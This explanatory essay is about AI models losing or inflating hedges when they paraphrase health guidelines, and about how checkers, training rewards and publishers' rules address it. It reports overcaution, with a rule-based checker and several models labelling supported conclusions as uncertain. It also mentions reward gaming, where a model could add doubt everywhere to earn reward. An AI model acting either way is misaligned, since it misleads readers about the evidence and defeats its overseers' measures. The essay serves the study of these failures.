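Direct quotation requires neither a template nor a paraphrase. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of hospital guidelines and had a model answer clinicians' questions with line numbers only. Software then printed those lines, so the model could not drop a word such as "may" from them.

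It can still choose the wrong lines. Three clinicians, all members of the research team, rated the results for 96 questions about acute care. They compared this method with one that told the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences:

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
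| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Asking for brevity made the model leave out important material, even though the prompt also told it to include anything critical to safety. Its answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, gave the main treatment but left out the stomach-protecting drug that patients should take with it.

Completeness made the answers longer. With the same model, answers built from line numbers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the smallest safe set, and the hospital guidelines were only about 750 words each. On national guidelines of about 5,200 words, one model's line-number answers averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. Few members of the public would read that much to find one exception. Quotation also keeps the guideline's technical language. Ive and colleagues designed the system for hospital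 staff, who need exact doses more than plain wording. For that purpose, it avoids the kind of loss that pharmacists found when GPT-4 rewrote NHS medicines guidelines.

One compromise is to let the model write plain sentences but attach a quotation to each. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and another model judged whether it supported every part of the claim.

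Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best result. Most of Claude's other claims had partial support, as when a sentence makes three points and the quotation covers two. Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations and found full support for 85.1% of Claude's claims. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims, but Claude had quoted too little to show it.

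This method can miss omitted exceptions. A model could restate WHO's one-line recommendation, quote it in full and pass both checks without mentioning the exception for people with diabetes.

### A second pass over the draft

A check for missing qualifiers has to work in both directions, from the draft to the source and from the source to the draft. For a leaflet, it could go like this:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
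2. For each claim, find the passage it came from and any other passage that limits it.
3. Compare the certainty, strength, population and size of effect, and mark any that changed.
4. Go through the qualifiers in the source and confirm that each one is in the draft or that an editor chose to leave it out.
5. Rewrite only the claims with problems, then compare them again.

If a draft contained the invented sweetener paraphrase, step 3 would show that "suggests" had become "don't", and step 4 would show that the exception was missing.

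Singha Roy and colleagues have automated something close to step 2 with their search for limiting evidence. They used it to score finished reports, not to repair them, so it isn't known how much it would improve a draft. The human rater often disagreed with the problems it flagged, so an editor using it would spend a good deal of time checking claims that were fine.

In the researchers' data, systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03). Asking a chatbot to use fewer sources therefore probably won't help. Making it open the pages it cites might help, because the researchers found that reading too little of them contributed to overstatement.

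*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a checker that an editor might find easier to use. It retrieves the evidence for a claim, scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence, and gives a short reason. A reason such as "the trials lasted only three months" is more useful to the editor than a score because it identifies what to fix. But the checker detects only overstatement, so a draft full of needless hedges would pass.

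Belem and colleagues suggest having the model write several versions and rejecting any that change the certainty. If 40% of rewrites change it, independently of one another, and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that four versions are all bad is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The real figure would be higher, because a model that drops a hedge from a sentence once will probably do so again, and because the checker does make mistakes. The method also needs four drafts and up to eight comparisons for every sentence, if the checker compares each draft with the original in both orders. That is practical for a leaflet, but perhaps not for a search engine that answers millions of questions.

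### A rule that produced too much caution

A checker can also go wrong in the other direction. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested an explicit rule for matching conclusions to evidence in *CalBrief*. They assembled 16 sets of AI research papers and 96 conclusions drawn from them. People had rated the support for 61 conclusions as "moderate" and for the other 35 as "weak".

CalBrief first has a model identify each paper's role and any gaps in the evidence. A fixed rule then assigns one of four labels:

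- "insufficient evidence" if no paper supports the conclusion
- "uncertain" if there is a relevant gap, such as a lack of outside validation, or an unresolved mismatch between what a test measures and what the conclusion says
- "moderate" if at least two kinds of paper support it and no serious gap remains
- "weak" in all other cases

Of the 61 moderate conclusions, the rule labeled 2 correctly and downgraded the other 59. It also downgraded 33 of the 35 weak ones to "insufficient evidence". Overall it got 3 of the 96 right, whereas answering "moderate" every time would have got 61 right.

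The rule caused only part of the fall in accuracy. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the same conclusions directly, first with two possible labels and then with four. Adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the options accounted for about 63% of the total fall. Information about gaps in the evidence accounted for about 1%, and the rest of CalBrief's procedure for about 36%.

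The 63% partly reflects the scoring. The human ratings never used the two extra labels, so a model that chose one was always marked wrong, even if its doubt was reasonable. When Fu and colleagues counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet did better than it had with only two options, but GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not. The sample is also small and does not concern health. Still, the results suggest that models will use extra ways to express doubt when they are offered, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

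CalBrief's central mistake was to treat limited claims as unsupported. One example is the statement that people in short trials who used sweeteners instead of sugar ended up slightly lighter. The lack of long trials is a reason not to claim a lasting effect, but this statement covers only short trials and doesn't need weakening. A checker that added "may" whenever it found a limitation would produce the over-hedging that advocates of plain wording complain about.

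Drafts based on official advice are easier to check because a guideline panel has usually rated the evidence already. The checker only has to confirm that the draft matches the panel's rating, instead of rating the evidence from the papers.

### Training models to preserve certainty

Developers could deal with the problem earlier, by rewarding models for rewrites that keep the source's certainty. Belem and colleagues propose this but haven't tried it. In their notation, a simple version of the reward would be:

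reward = quality of the rewrite − λ × |δ|

Here λ sets how heavily a shift counts. The vertical bars make the penalty the same for a shift in either direction. Without them, the model could earn extra reward by adding doubt everywhere. The formula would also need a separate penalty for omissions, because δ has no value for a claim that the rewrite leaves out.

The closest training method that researchers have tested, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), fine-tunes models so that their wording matches their own internal uncertainty. The training greatly improved this match without making answers less accurate. But a paraphrase should express the source's uncertainty rather than the model's. A model trained this way might drop WHO's "may" if its own confidence about sweeteners were high.

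The training most relevant to conditions is in MedGuideX, which used its guideline programs to write questions where changing one fact about a patient changes the right decision. A question about sweeteners, for example, would describe someone without diabetes, then ask what the right decision would be if that person had it. Training on these questions and ordinary ones from the same programs raised a small model's average score on four tests of clinical reasoning from 53.3% to 58.8%. None of the tests involved paraphrasing, so it isn't clear whether a model that applies exceptions better also mentions them more often.

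Training models to keep hedges and conditions is the most expensive remedy, and only developers can do it for the most popular chatbots. It is also the only remedy that would help people who type "summarize this" and never check the answer.

### Human review and publishers' rules

Publishers of health evidence mostly rely on people to catch these errors. HIET-1 offers some support for this, since its reviewers corrected numerical errors before any reader saw the summaries. But one reviewer may not be enough to catch changes in wording. When three pharmacists checked NHS guidelines that GPT-4 had rewritten, they never all flagged the same change in meaning. Giving reviewers a list of fields to compare would probably help more than another general read-through.

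In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organizations that publish evidence reviews set out a joint policy in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The policy allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review. Authors remain responsible for the content, and a person must oversee the AI's work.

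Authors must also disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgments. This includes ratings of the certainty of evidence, text that summarizes its overall strength, and plain language summaries. They must name the tool, its version and the date, and explain why they used it and what its limits are. Fixing spelling or grammar generally needs no disclosure, although Claude Haiku deleted a student's "perhaps" when asked to correct only grammar. Flemyng and colleagues set no maximum error rate and don't require authors to compare hedges with the source. Cochrane now also requires authors to declare financial and other interests related to AI.

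Cochrane's translation guidance contains the rule that comes closest to protecting hedges directly. It classes abstracts, conclusions and plain language summaries as high-risk content. A qualified translator must revise everything AI produces, correct omissions and additions, and make sure the terms match GRADE's wording. If there isn't time for a proper revision, the team shouldn't use AI. An agency could apply the same rules to a leaflet in its original language, since turning a guideline into plain English puts "may" and "probably" at similar risk.

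These rules apply only to the people who write and translate for the organizations, so a search engine that summarizes a published Cochrane review doesn't have to follow them, even if the review's translators carefully preserved the hedges.
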